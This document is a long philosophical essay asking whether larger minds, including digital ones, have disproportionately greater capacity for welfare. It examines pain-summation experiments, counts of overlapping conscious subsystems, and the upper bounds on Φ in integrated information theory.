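A ceiling on hedonic intensity would create a further difficulty. Suppose no part of an experience can feel better than +10, however well it fits with the rest. The best possible experience then has every part at +10, and its value is ten times the number of parts. Harmony may help the parts reach +10, but it can't raise them above it. On Trammell's version of organic unity, a ceiling would therefore limit welfare capacity to growing in proportion to the number of parts, even if large minds found it easier to be happy. Moore's version avoids this because the bonus isn't included in the intensity of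 any single part.

### Atomism and holism

An experience can be added up only if it has parts. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, considers what it would mean for one creature to be more conscious than another, and rejects the main objections from philosophers who think the idea is confused. Whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and Lee argues that most theories imply that it does. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, also reject the claim that "more conscious" makes no sense in ordinary language.

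Lee discusses atomism, the theory that a total experience consists of many indivisible atomic experiences. An atomist can naturally say that a creature with more of these atoms is more conscious. This kind of degree is the closest to Trammell's experience size, though Trammell doesn't need the parts to be indivisible. It differs from the sense in which people are more conscious when they are alert than when they are falling asleep.

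Atomism would make growth easier to measure, because if atoms exist, we could in principle count them. It would then make sense to say that one experience is two thousand times as large as another. But we might not be able to count the atoms through introspection. In the earlier paper, Lee argued that experiences could have a fine structure that introspection can't detect, much as several photographic layers can blend into one image. Each layer affects how the image looks, but viewers can't pick out the layers. Lee thinks we don't yet have the tools to find out whether our experiences are like this.

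Atomism makes it natural to say that more atoms mean more welfare, but it gives no reason to expect welfare to grow faster than the number of atoms. If each atom has the same range of intensities wherever it occurs, twice as many atoms have twice the capacity.

Holists reject the idea that experience is built from independent pieces. Bayne (2010) argues that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. We can pick out a pain or a patch of colour within an experience, but it was never a separate experience that had to be joined to the others.

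Bayne's main argument is that atomists need a mechanism to join their atoms of experience. If the brain had one, we would expect it to fail occasionally and leave a patient with scattered fragments of experience, and Bayne knows of no disorder in which this happens. The senses also influence one another before we become aware of anything. People shown one flash while hearing two beeps often see two flashes. When researchers dub the sound "ba" over a film of someone mouthing "ga", viewers tend to hear "da". These effects count against treating sight and hearing as separate streams of experience, although an atomist could respond by dividing experience into different atoms.

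An atomist might argue that if a pain in the left leg were removed from a person's whole experience, what remained could have been a complete experience on its own. So perhaps it was already an independent unit while the pain was present. Bayne compares this to a football match with five minutes of stoppage time. The referee could have ended it after four, but that doesn't mean a complete shorter match was taking place inside the longer one. Bayne also doubts that a pain in the leg could exist without some wider sense of the body.

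Holism still allows one experience to be larger than another, just as one quilt can have more squares than another. It also allows different parts to have different effects: Bayne points out that toothache makes people go to the dentist and thirst makes them go to the fridge. So a holist can accept that one arm hurts and the other doesn't. But a holist can't infer a part's value inside the whole from its value outside it. This allows for Moore's bonus but gives no reason to think that the bonus grows faster than the size of the experience.

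Bayne's view of the brain does suggest one modest route to superlinear growth. Activity in the brain area that processes visual motion helps to explain why someone sees movement, but a slice of that area alone in a bottle would presumably see nothing, because it has to work with more general machinery that all of a person's experiences share. If this shared machinery needs the same amount of compute however large the experience is, it takes up a smaller share of a larger mind's compute. That share would already be small in a large mind, so a vast mind would gain little advantage over it.

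Other holistic theories suggest the opposite. On global workspace theory, many processes in the brain compete to broadcast information to all the others, and the information that wins becomes conscious. Bayne notes that the theory's defenders typically hold that only one representation enters the workspace at a time. If so, adding more competing processes might improve the quality of what is broadcast without making the experience larger.

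### Does pain add up?

Pain researchers have studied something close to Trammell's example of aching arms. When a painful stimulus covers more of the body, people usually report more pain, an effect called spatial summation. *Pain and the sum of parts*, an article from the International Association for the Study of Pain, explains that the pain becomes more intense as well as more widespread.

Nastaj, Skalski and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial summation of pain is associated with pain expectations*, asked 68 healthy people to put one hand in water at about 5°C. They divided the hand into five segments, starting at the fingertips. Each person did one series of one-minute immersions in which the area grew from one segment to five, and another in which it shrank from five to one. Three times during each immersion, participants rated their pain from 0 (no pain) to 100 (the worst pain imaginable).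 Compared with one segment, average ratings were 4.1 points higher for two segments, 9.9 for three, 17.2 for four and 23.7 for five.

Pain rose nearly in a straight line with area, but not in proportion to it. Nastaj and colleagues report that five times the area did not produce five times the pain. For that, the rating for one segment would have to be about 6, a quarter of the 23.7-point difference between one segment and five. A straight line that starts well above zero gives this result, because pain per segment falls as the number of segments rises.

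Participants predicted their pain before each immersion, and their predictions give a rough idea of the ratio. People who predicted more pain generally reported more. On average, participants expected about 18 points for one segment and 39 for five when the area was growing, and about 13 and 39 when it was shrinking. They therefore expected five segments to hurt two or three times as much as one, which corresponds to an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7.

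Other experiments also found that pain grew less than proportionally. Adamczyk, Manthey and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear increase of pain in distance-based and area-based spatial summation*, gave 31 volunteers painful electrical stimulation through up to five electrodes in a line. Reported pain rose logarithmically, so each extra electrode tended to add less than the one before. Summation was greater when the pain was mild. Adamczyk told Science in Poland that this supports the idea of a "centre" in the nervous system that constantly tries to contain pain.

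The order of stimulation can also matter. Nastaj and colleagues based their design on a study by Serge Marchand and Pierre Arsenault, who had people put an arm into painfully hot water in eight stages. Pain increased with area when people started with the whole arm in the water, but not when they started with the fingertips and worked upwards. Marchand and Arsenault suggested that gradually enlarging the area also gradually activates the body's own pain suppression.

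Mild warmth comes closer to a simple sum. According to *Thermal illusions for thermal displays*, a review of research on temperature perception, people can just detect a warm stimulus of half the intensity if it covers twice the area. This trade-off usually disappears near the point where heat becomes painful. It also concerns the faintest warmth people notice, so it tells us little about the extremes of pleasure and pain that set welfare capacity.

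### What the ratings measure

These experiments would be strong evidence against Trammell's summing rule if pain ratings measured total welfare, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do. One is that the rating scale stops at 100, while a sum over the parts of an experience has no such limit. Someone who rates the pain from one segment at 25 can't rate the pain from five segments at 125.

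Another possibility is that the participants were rating how *intense* their pain was. Trammell's argument depends on the difference between how intense pain is and how much of it there is. Nastaj and colleagues cite research in which spatial summation disappeared when the painful areas were more than 30 centimetres apart for cold, or 10 centimetres for heat. If the ratings measured total welfare, a cold ache in each hand would be no worse than an ache in one, as long as the hands were more than 30 centimetres apart. More plausibly, the second ache made people worse off without making the pain more intense.

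If the ratings are read as intensity, the same data that seem to show sublinear growth could show superlinear growth. Suppose that five times as much of the hand hurts, and that every part of it hurts twice as much as it would alone. Trammell's rule then gives ten times as much pain, for an exponent of about 1.4. Which reading is right depends on what people mean when they give a single number for a whole hand.

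Another experiment makes the superlinear reading less likely. Adamczyk, Katra and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Tuning in Nociceptive Processing Is Driven by Attention*, had 40 volunteers put the thumb side of a hand, the little-finger side or both sides into water at 5°C. When people gave one overall rating, both sides together hurt more than either side alone. When they rated the two sides separately during the same kind of immersion, the extra pain disappeared. If each side hurt no more than it would have alone, the two add up to about twice the pain of one side, with no superlinear bonus. But rating the sides separately may have changed the pain itself, since people who attended to only one side also reported less pain.

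Ratings may also fail to measure what makes pain bad. Lee's earlier paper discusses pain asymbolia, a condition in which people with certain brain damage say that they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. The usual explanation is that pain has a sensory component and an unpleasant one, which can occur separately. A rating of pain intensity might reflect the sensation more closely than the unpleasantness, but on a hedonic theory pain reduces welfare because it is unpleasant.

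These experiments varied how much of one person's experience was painful, while the person's brain stayed the same size. They can help us choose a rule for combining the parts of an experience, but even with a perfect measure of unpleasantness, they couldn't show what would happen to those parts if the brain grew.

### Limited attention

The effect of attention on pain suggests a different problem for the argument from larger experience. Pain outside a person's attention may add little to their suffering. If attention can also cover only part of the body at once, then once pain fills it, putting another arm in an ice bath may not make the person suffer more.

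Trammell thinks that attention extends to the whole of a person's experience, though more strongly to some parts than others. If all of him except one arm were in an ice bath, he would be far from indifferent about whether that arm went in too. He also points out that the scope of attention could differ between species, in which case some minds would still have a greater capacity for welfare than others.

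If the amount of attention is fixed, the sum effectively becomes an average. Suppose a mind has 100 units of attention, and each part's contribution to welfare is its intensity times the attention it gets. With 100 parts, each gets one unit. With 1,000 parts, each gets a tenth of a unit, and the total is the same. A larger field of experience would then not increase welfare capacity.

Some evidence suggests that parts of an experience compete in this way. People who lose one sense often rely more on the others, and Trammell allows that deaf people's other experiences may become so rich that their overall welfare capacity exceeds that of hearing people. But this evidence is about how a brain of a given size divides its resources, and a larger brain might have more attention to divide.

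A more radical objection is that unpleasantness isn't spread over the field. On this view, a burn produces a sensation located in the hand, a general feeling of badness with no location, and a pull of attention towards the hand. Physical pain and the pain of rejection, which has no obvious place in the body, seem to involve some of the same brain regions. More sensations would then give the general feeling more causes without creating more places where suffering is felt. Trammell finds it hard to deny that one hand can hurt while the other doesn't, and suggests that a feeling of badness located in the burning hand would guide behaviour better than a vague sense that things had got worse. His critic answers that the pull of attention could provide this guidance by itself.

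Digital minds need not share human limits on attention. A designer could give a larger mind both a larger field of experience and more attention. If both grew in proportion to compute, each part of the field would get as much attention as before, and welfare capacity would also grow in proportion to compute. For capacity to grow faster, total attention would have to grow faster than compute, and a larger field does not make that likely.

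## The argument from interactions between a mind's parts

A mind with twice as many parts has about four times as many pairs of parts. If welfare comes from interactions between parts rather than from each part separately, welfare capacity might grow much faster than size.

Some people believe in fast growth without any such count. In *Super additivity of consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer calls it absurd that ten animals with 100-gram brains should have about the same moral weight as one animal with a 1-kilogram brain. The writer thinks consciousness obviously grows far more than linearly with a neural network's nodes, connections and speed, but presents this as an intuition that no observation could test. The writer also allows that pain may level off among large vertebrates, because pain is simple and their brains are all complex. This would be a large exception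 to fast growth in welfare capacity.

*On Moral Scaling Laws*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, goes further by working out what could be counted. It assumes hedonism and describes several possible laws of growth without endorsing any of them. The essay is about moral worth, but under hedonism moral worth depends on how good or bad experiences feel, so the same counts can apply to welfare capacity. Here n is a number of parts, not an amount of compute.

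### Parts, pairs and products

The cortex contains many small columns of neurons with similar structures. Suppose each column contributes some pleasure or pain independently of the others. The total is then the sum of the contributions, as on Trammell's summing rule, and the scaling exponent is 1.

Now suppose that each pair of parts contributes instead. A mind with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs. Two separate 50-part minds have 1,225 pairs each, or 2,450 in total. Dividing the mind therefore removes the 2,500 pairs that had one member on each side, which is more than half of the original pairs. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for large minds the exponent is close to 2.

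The essay's own version counts only interactions between parts with different roles, so the total is the product of the number of parts in each role. With three roles and 30 parts in each, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 combinations. Doubling the number of parts in every role gives 216,000, eight times as many, whereas two separate minds of the original size would have 54,000 between them. In general, multiplying the number of parts in every role by some factor multiplies the total by that factor raised to the power of the number of roles.

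This argument works only if the number of parts in every role grows. One of the essay's examples is the reinforcement that each cortical column receives from each of the clusters of neurons deeper in the brain. With 10 clusters and 1,000 columns, there are 10,000 such links. Doubling the columns to 2,000 only doubles the links to 20,000. To get four times as many links, a brain would need twice as many clusters as well, and a brain could easily get bigger by adding columns alone.

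### Interactions that never happen

Most of these combinations are only *possible* interactions. Under the essay's hypothetical law, each part's possible interactions increase as the fifth power of the mind's size, so each part of a brain 100 times as large would have 10 billion times as many. Surely some of these would never affect what any part does. If only interactions that have effects count, the exponent is lower and could fall below 1.

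How quickly interactions increase with a mind's size depends on how many partners each part actually has. If each of n parts interacts with m others, there are n × m/2 interacting pairs. With 20 partners each, 100 parts form 1,000 pairs and 200 parts form 2,000, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of parts. If m instead rises with the square root of n, the number of pairs grows as n^1.5. A designer could give a larger mind denser connections, though each interaction would take some compute.

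Even real interactions may not each add welfare. A part might add up signals from 100 others and then either fire or stay silent. We could count 100 contributions, one for each signal, or only one, since the part makes a single response. On the second count, welfare capacity again grows in proportion to the number of parts, however densely they are connected. The essay suggests that each interaction might matter independently, but doesn't argue that it does.

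Brain research gives little help in choosing between these counts. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* concludes from studies of pain that patterns of brain activity matter more than the number of active neurons. This makes it plausible that feeling depends on how parts work together, but it doesn't show that the amount of feeling is proportional to the number of pairs of parts.

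### Counting overlapping subsystems

The essay's exponential law comes from counting subjects. Someone who lost a square millimetre of cortex would still be conscious. Perhaps, then, the rest of that person's brain is already a conscious subject even while the brain is intact. The same would be true of the brain without a different square millimetre, and so on.

Suppose a mind of 100 parts would survive the loss of any three or fewer. It then has 166,751 qualifying subsystems: the whole mind, 100 with one part removed, 4,950 with two removed and 161,700 with three removed. A mind of 200 parts that would survive the loss of any six or fewer, which is also up to 3 per cent, has about 85 billion qualifying subsystems.

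| What counts | Two minds of 100 parts | One mind of 200 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 200 | 200 |
| Pairs of parts | 9,900 | 19,900 |
| Subsystems missing at most 3 parts | 333,502 | 1,333,501 |
| Subsystems missing at most 3 per cent of parts | 333,502 | about 85 billion |

The last two rows differ only in how much damage the larger mind can survive. If it can lose at most three parts, the count grows roughly as the cube of the mind's size. The count grows exponentially only if the number of parts a mind can lose rises in proportion to its size.

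Robustness can therefore matter more than size. A mind of 100 parts that could survive losing any six would have about 1.3 billion qualifying subsystems, over 7,000 times as many as before, with no extra parts. The essay accepts that, on this law, robust minds would matter vastly more than fragile ones of similar size. But it is hard to see why being able to survive an injury should make an uninjured mind so much happier.

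The case for counting such subsystems is stronger for the two halves of the brain. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, explains that surgeons sometimes treat severe seizures by removing or disconnecting a whole hemisphere, and some patients go on to finish college and hold regular jobs. In the Wada test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere while the patient uses the other to name and remember things, then switch sides. Blackmon argues that anything that experiences losing a hemisphere must have experienced interacting with it beforehand. If consciousness depends only on a thing's intrinsic physical properties, the surviving hemisphere was already conscious, and a normal brain has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole brain.

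A small brain with two hemispheres would have three minds, just as a large one would, so this count does not favour large brains. The number of minds grows quickly with brain size only if we take Blackmon's further step and count as separate minds the brain without any one neuron, without any two, and so on. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it would contain about 86 billion minds that lack just one neuron and about 3.7 billion trillion that lack two.

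The philosopher Thomas Nagel worried that once we accept more than one mind per brain, the number of minds becomes arbitrary. Blackmon replies that we don't know how much brain a mind needs, and that we didn't know this before either. That reply may be enough to defend the existence of many minds, but the growth rate depends on how much brain a mind needs, as the table shows.

The LessWrong essay defends overlap with a thought experiment in which surgeons slowly separate a healthy person's hemispheres. Before the operation there seems to be one subject, and afterwards there are two. If the change happens when the surgeons cut the last nerve fibre, reconnecting a single pair of fibres would end two subjects and restore one. It would be strange for so little communication to have that effect, and one might wonder whether a conversation could do the same to two people. If the change happens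 earlier, it happens at some arbitrary threshold. Both problems are avoided if the hemispheres were already subjects before the operation.

This is a reasonable argument against a sharp boundary between one subject and two, but the exponential count also relies on a sharp boundary, because it treats a subsystem missing three parts as a full subject and one missing four as not a subject at all. If being a subject is instead a matter of degree, the separation of the hemispheres could also be gradual, and we wouldn't need to suppose there were two complete subjects from the start.

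### The same activity, counted many times

Any two of the 166,751 subsystems share at least 94 of the mind's 100 parts, because each lacks at most three. If we allow only subsystems that don't overlap, just one qualifies, both in this mind and in the mind of 200 parts. The count therefore grows from 166,751 to 85 billion only if we allow overlap.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, shows how easily such counts become inflated. Tomasik's body is one system, the body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of the forehead is another, and there are astronomically many more like these. Tomasik thinks they should be counted as one, or else that the systems with irrelevant extras should count for vastly less. Similarly, if a mind had ten idle parts, each could be in or out of any subsystem, so together they would multiply the count by 1,024 without changing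 anything the mind does.

Banning overlap altogether also causes problems. In the philosopher Ned Block's "China brain" thought experiment, the people of China use radios to carry out the functions of a single brain. Tomasik argues that if the resulting system is conscious, we shouldn't ignore either it or the citizens, who are still conscious themselves. He finds no satisfactory rule and continues, for now, to count the most salient systems at each level of organisation.

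The total grows much more slowly if groups are counted by level. Suppose the parts form pairs, the pairs form groups of four, and so on up to the whole mind, and every group counts in proportion to its size. Each level then contributes as much as all the single parts together. A mind of 1,024 parts has 11 levels and a total of 11,264, while a mind of 2,048 parts has 12 levels and a total of 24,576. The larger mind's total is only about 9 per cent more than the combined total of two smaller minds.

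*Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (Sider 2003) gives a reason to count only the whole. A house without one of its windows would still be a house, but we don't say that an intact house contains a second house made of everything except that window. Sider thinks "conscious" works the same way, so a large part of a conscious being doesn't count as a second conscious being. He admits that the part has all the internal features it needs to be conscious and that only a technicality disqualifies it. A technicality about how we use a word seems a poor reason to ignore suffering. But Sider also points out that these overlapping things share a brain and think the same thoughts, so their experiences aren't distinct or independent, which is a better reason not to add up their pains.

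Even if every subsystem counts, each may be worth less as their number grows. *On Moral Scaling Laws* notes that exponential growth would disappear if the average worth of a subsystem fell exponentially at a matching rate. The rates would match without any coincidence if each part's activity had a fixed value that was divided among all the subsystems that include it. The total would then equal the combined value of the parts, however many subsystems there were, and would grow in proportion to the number of parts.

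In *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, Builes and Hare consider an even larger population of overlapping minds. If every collection of a person's smallest particles is an object, a person with n particles has 2^n − 1 parts, and adding one particle roughly doubles that number. Not all of these parts would be conscious, but a slightly heavier person would still contain vastly more conscious beings than a lighter one. Nearly all the conscious beings on Earth would then be parts of the most massive conscious animal, presumably a whale. A randomly chosen conscious being would almost certainly be one of these parts, so finding that you are not part of a whale would be strong evidence that so many overlapping conscious beings don't exist.

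Neither author accepts the argument. One denies that learning who you are should change your mind about metaphysics. The other thinks that all the conscious parts of a person would be aware of exactly the same things, so there would be no further question about which of them you are. Anyone who accepts the second reply will find it hard to explain why a billion such parts would contain more suffering than one.

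### Conscious subsystems in real brains

In their Rethink Priorities report *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules assess the more modest proposal that brains contain subsystems with experiences the person can't access or report. The premises of the argument for this are that some subsystems would be conscious in isolation, and that anything that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

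A human brain has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken's. If there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a chicken has one and a human has about 400. To allow for doubt, Fischer and colleagues give each premise a probability of 0.2, so the chance that both are true is 0.04, and the expected number of subjects in a human brain is about 17.

Neither figure shows superlinear growth. The first is proportional to the number of neurons, because Fischer and colleagues assume that the subsystems don't overlap. The second corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5, because most of the probability goes to the view that each brain has one subject. In a comment on the report, Roelofs objected that assuming no overlap seems unmotivated, since the argument already allows one conscious thing to be part of another. But Roelofs expects that without this assumption the number of subsystems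 would become indeterminate, in which case it would have no definite growth rate.

Fischer and colleagues think the premises and the conclusion deserve little credence. Many theories of consciousness identify brain processes that accompany people's reports of experience. Finding a similar process in a subsystem that can't report anything is weak evidence that the subsystem is conscious, unless the theory also explains what consciousness is. Such explanations are much more controversial.

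Functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their roles in a larger system, doesn't support the first premise either. A human brain has about 420,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but that doesn't mean it contains 420,000 subsystems that work like fruit flies. Unlike a fly's brain, which evolved to keep a fly alive, a piece of human brain evolved to do a small job for a human. Some functions that feeling may require, such as selective attention, probably don't occur thousands of times in one brain. The extra neurons may add detail to perception instead.

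Hidden subjects might also have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, or have feelings unrelated to the person's own. If we can't tell whether helping the person helps or harms the hidden subjects, the possible benefits and harms to them cancel out in expectation.

The practical case for favouring large brains is weaker still. Theories that make conscious subsystems likely also tend to make it likely that tiny animals are conscious, and there are a great many tiny animals. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates of 1.5 to 2.5 million mites on an average human body and 20 quadrillion ants alive at any moment. If human and chicken welfare count equally, even the lowest estimate Fischer and colleagues cite implies that campaigns for farmed chickens do about 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Chickens would have subsystems too, and even if humans had 400 times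 as many, the chicken campaigns would still do more good per dollar.

Giving the exponential count a low probability wouldn't be enough to cancel its effect. Someone who gave it one chance in a million would still expect about 85,000 subjects in the mind of 200 parts, and only about one in the mind of 100. Fischer and colleagues doubt that we should maximise expected value when our probabilities are this fragile. We could just as easily invent a theory on which small brains have the most intense feelings because they can't dampen them. They recommend looking for ways to test such ideas and, in the meantime, strictly limiting the resources we devote to acting on them.

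## The argument from integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed since the early 2000s, also gives great weight to combinations of a mind's parts, but treats them as the structure of one subject's experience rather than as extra subjects. In IIT, a quantity called Φ (big phi) measures how conscious a system is. Its highest possible value grows faster than any power of the number of parts. If welfare capacity rose in proportion to Φ, one large mind of the right design could have vastly more of it than many smaller minds built from the same parts.

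### From a causal model to Φ

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with five features they attribute to every conceivable experience: it exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. They then ask what a physical system must be like for its causes and effects to have the same features.

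Integrated information theory describes a system with a causal model. The model lists the system's units, such as neurons or logic gates, and each unit's state, such as on or off. It also includes a table that gives, for each state of the whole system, the probability of every possible next state. In principle, an investigator could fill in the table by forcing the units into each state in turn and watching what happened. The material of the units matters only if it changes the table.

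The first calculation finds how strongly the system's present state determines its own next state. If that next state has probability p given the present state, and probability q on average over all possible present states, the system's intrinsic information about it is p × log₂(p/q), measured in ibits. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of four on–off units that interact without any randomness. Here p is 1 and q is 1/16, so the result is 4 ibits. If one of the units goes to its expected state only 60 per cent of the time, p falls to 0.6 and the result to about 1.95 ibits. A matching calculation works backwards from the present state to its most likely cause.

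The next step tests whether the system works as a whole. The investigator divides it into parts, replaces the signals between them with random noise, and measures how much intrinsic information is lost. The theory uses the division that loses the least information relative to the number of connections it could sever, because a system is only as unified as its most weakly connected parts. The loss across that division is the *system integrated information*, written φ (small phi). It is zero if some part of the system sends signals to the rest but receives none back. Among overlapping sets of units, only the set with the highest φ is conscious.

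φ picks out the conscious system, and Φ measures how conscious it is. To find Φ, the investigator examines every set of units inside the system, including single units. A set forms a *distinction* if it has a cause and an effect within the system that its parts can't account for separately. Distinctions form a *relation* when their causes or effects overlap. For example, if one distinction determines that units 1 and 2 will be on, and another determines that units 2 and 3 will be on, a relation joins them at unit 2. Each distinction and each relation has its own amount of integrated information, and Φ is the total.

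### How high Φ could go

In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) calculated limits on these quantities for systems of on–off units. A cut can't destroy more ibits than the number of connections it severs, so with the cuts the theory allows, a system of n units has a φ of at most n(n − 1). Each set of units can form at most one distinction, so the system can have at most 2^n − 1 distinctions. Each set of distinctions can form at most one relation, so it can have at most 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations.

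| Upper limit | Two systems of 4 units | One system of 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| System integrated information (φ) | 24 in total | 56 |
| Distinctions | 30 | 255 |
| Relations | 65,534 | about 5.8 × 10^76 |

In large systems, the limit on φ grows roughly as the square of the number of units. The limit on distinctions grows exponentially. The limit on relations grows so fast that adding a single unit roughly squares it, so a ninth unit would raise it to about 6.7 × 10^153. A power law would need an exponent of 240 to match the growth from four units to eight, and that exponent would be far too low for the next doubling, to sixteen.

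The extra compute needed for the larger system hardly affects the comparison. If compute depended on the number of connections instead of the number of units, one densely connected system of eight units would require compute for 56 connections, and two systems of four would require it for 24 in total. That is a difference of just over a factor of two, while the limits on relations differ by a factor of about 10^72.

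### What a system needs to approach the limits

These figures are upper bounds, and no system of more than one unit can reach all of them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved that if a set of units has the highest possible integrated information, no smaller set within it can reach its own maximum over any of the same targets. The whole adds nothing if its parts already account for everything. In the extreme case where every unit completely determines its own next state, no combination of units has any integrated effect.

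This conflict lowers the limits, but they still grow extremely steeply. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi designed networks of up to eight units that came close to a tighter limit. The total for distinctions still roughly doubled with each added unit, and the total for relations grew faster than exponentially. These networks were deterministic, so each state always led to the same next state. Symmetry also helped, because the total for relations is highest when distinctions that cover the same number of units have equal integrated information. Randomly wired systems lack this symmetry. Dense, grid-like systems are more likely to have it, though a network with high totals in one state may have low totals in another.

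The way units are connected can affect Φ far more than the number of units. Albantakis and colleagues compared several networks of six units, all in the same state. In one, the units formed a ring and each copied the unit before it. The ring was a single conscious system by the theory's standards, but its Φ was only 7.65, because single units formed all its distinctions. Another network, a lattice with varied and overlapping connections, had 27 of the 63 possible distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452, about 1,500 times as high as the ring's. Even the lattice had only about one six-trillionth of the maximum possible number of relations.

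In another example from Albantakis and colleagues, a five-unit network had a Φ of about 22 when all its units were active or able to become active. When they disabled one unit, the remaining four had a Φ of 3.35. Losing a fifth of the units therefore removed about 85 per cent of Φ, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 8.5. But one of their three-unit networks had a Φ of 21, so adding units does not guarantee a much higher Φ.

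Noise can leave a larger system with less intrinsic information than a smaller one. Suppose each unit independently goes to its expected state 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Intrinsic information is then about 9 ibits for 10 units, 36 for 100 and only 0.04 for 1,000, because all 1,000 units are very unlikely to behave as expected at once. To have high intrinsic information, a large system needs either extremely reliable units or unreliable units combined into larger, reliable ones. The theory allows the second option, and Tononi and Boly (2025) conjecture in *Integrated Information Theory* that such hierarchies may be critical for large conscious systems.

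If six units form three tightly linked pairs with only faint signals between the pairs, the theory treats them as three small systems. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, may be a real example. It has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet widespread damage to it doesn't directly affect consciousness. Tononi and Boly attribute this to its largely independent modules, which mostly pass signals in one direction.

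Growth alone also doesn't make a system harder to divide. In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) studied a model network of infinite size, using a simplified measure based on an earlier version of the theory. Integration was finite except at certain critical points, where the connections were just strong enough for the units to start acting collectively. Their measure is closer to φ than to Φ, so their result doesn't contradict the steep limits on relations. But under the theory, a system's relations count only if the system is integrated as a whole.

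### Only one of the overlapping systems counts

The theory's rule against overlapping conscious systems is called *exclusion*. Without it, a brain would contain billions of nearly identical subjects, because the brain minus any one neuron would count as another subject. Those smaller sets of neurons can still contribute distinctions to the experience of the whole system.

Marshall and colleagues applied the rule to a network of eight units. The units separated into a group of five with a φ of 0.12, a pair with 0.06 and a single unit with 0.49. Several other combinations had integrated information, but each overlapped with one of these three and had a lower φ. The group of five became strongly integrated only when its fifth unit completed a loop. Adding a sixth would have created a weak link and lowered φ.

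Exclusion can therefore prevent a large mind from existing. In one of the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues studied, the whole had a φ of 0.15, but a set of four of its units had 0.27. The four were conscious as a group, the six were not, and the remaining two formed a separate system with a low φ. The rule compares only φ, so it can exclude a larger system however much Φ that system would have had. To create a vast mind, someone would have to make the whole more integrated than every part, which gets harder as the number of possible parts grows.

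### Why ordinary computers score so low

According to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, computers break up into many small systems with trivial Φ, however intelligently they behave. The standard example, from *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), compares a network of four logic gates with a simple 117-gate computer that simulates it. The two always produce the same output from the same input. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the four-gate network a Φ of 391.25 ibits and the computer less than 6, even though the computer has 29 times as many gates.

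According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the computer as a whole has a φ of zero, and its fragments would have the same causal structures whatever it was simulating. On this view, simulations of someone in ecstasy and someone in agony would involve the same trivial experiences, if any.

On IIT, whether a machine could be conscious depends on how its hardware is arranged, not on whether it is made of silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. *AI and Consciousness* goes further, describing IIT as potentially a very liberal theory of machine consciousness, on which engineers could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. The two claims are compatible, because engineers could do this by building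 a large lattice of physical units instead of running a large program on ordinary chips.

This changes what the argument implies for someone with a fixed amount of compute. On ordinary chips, a program a thousand times as large uses a thousand times as many fragments, each about as conscious as before. Total Φ then grows roughly in proportion to the hardware, and no vast mind appears. Only someone who can design the circuits can get the enormous gains. Even then, compute is a poor measure of size, because two machines that perform the same calculations can have very different amounts of Φ.

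### From consciousness to welfare

So far, the argument concerns amounts of consciousness. To apply to welfare, it needs the further premise that welfare capacity rises with Φ. That premise doesn't follow from the mathematics, and even if it is true, it isn't enough to show that welfare capacity grows superlinearly.

Suppose one mind of eight units and two minds of four units each had as many relations as the ceiling allows. If welfare capacity were proportional to the number of relations, the larger mind would have about 10^72 times the combined capacity of the two smaller ones. If capacity were equal to the base-2 logarithm of that number, the larger mind would have a capacity of 255 and the smaller ones a combined capacity of 30. If the logarithm were taken twice, the figures would be 8 and about 7.8, so capacity would be almost exactly proportional to size. In all three cases, more Φ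 brings more capacity. The argument for vast minds therefore needs a claim about *how fast* welfare capacity rises with Φ, which IIT doesn't provide.

IIT's defenders connect consciousness with value. Tononi and Boly call consciousness "the only existence worth being". *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) describes a world where AI on digital computers performs every task as well as humans do but nobody is conscious, and concludes that it would have no meaning. These remarks imply that consciousness is necessary for anything to matter to anyone, but not that doubling a mind's Φ would double the pleasure it can feel, or increase it at all.

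The theory also allows for experience without pleasure or pain. Albantakis and colleagues list mood among the features that experiences often have but could lack. Tononi and Boly say that people can both conceive of and have experiences without emotion. They also predict that a brain whose neurons are mostly silent but still ready to respond could support a vivid experience of vast, luminous space without thoughts or a self. A mind might be highly conscious in this way without any capacity for suffering.

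Tononi and Boly think it is too early to explain pain in the theory's terms, but they offer a rough sketch. A pain in the fingertip might combine one structure for its burning quality, another for its location, and others for its duration and its relevance to oneself. The pain's unpleasantness might come from a structure that represents the concept "bad". If so, how much a mind suffers may depend on a fairly small part of its experience, and a mind could gain enormous amounts of visual or spatial structure without being able to suffer more.

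The best case for the premise is Tononi and Boly's further idea that the degree to which something exists within an experience depends on the integrated information of the corresponding part of the structure. A pain would then be greater if it had more relations to the rest of the experience. A single distinction can take part in slightly more than half of all possible relations, so the maximum integrated information of a single pain grows almost as fast as that of the whole mind. Even a mild toothache in a vast mind could contain more integrated information than all the pains in human history.

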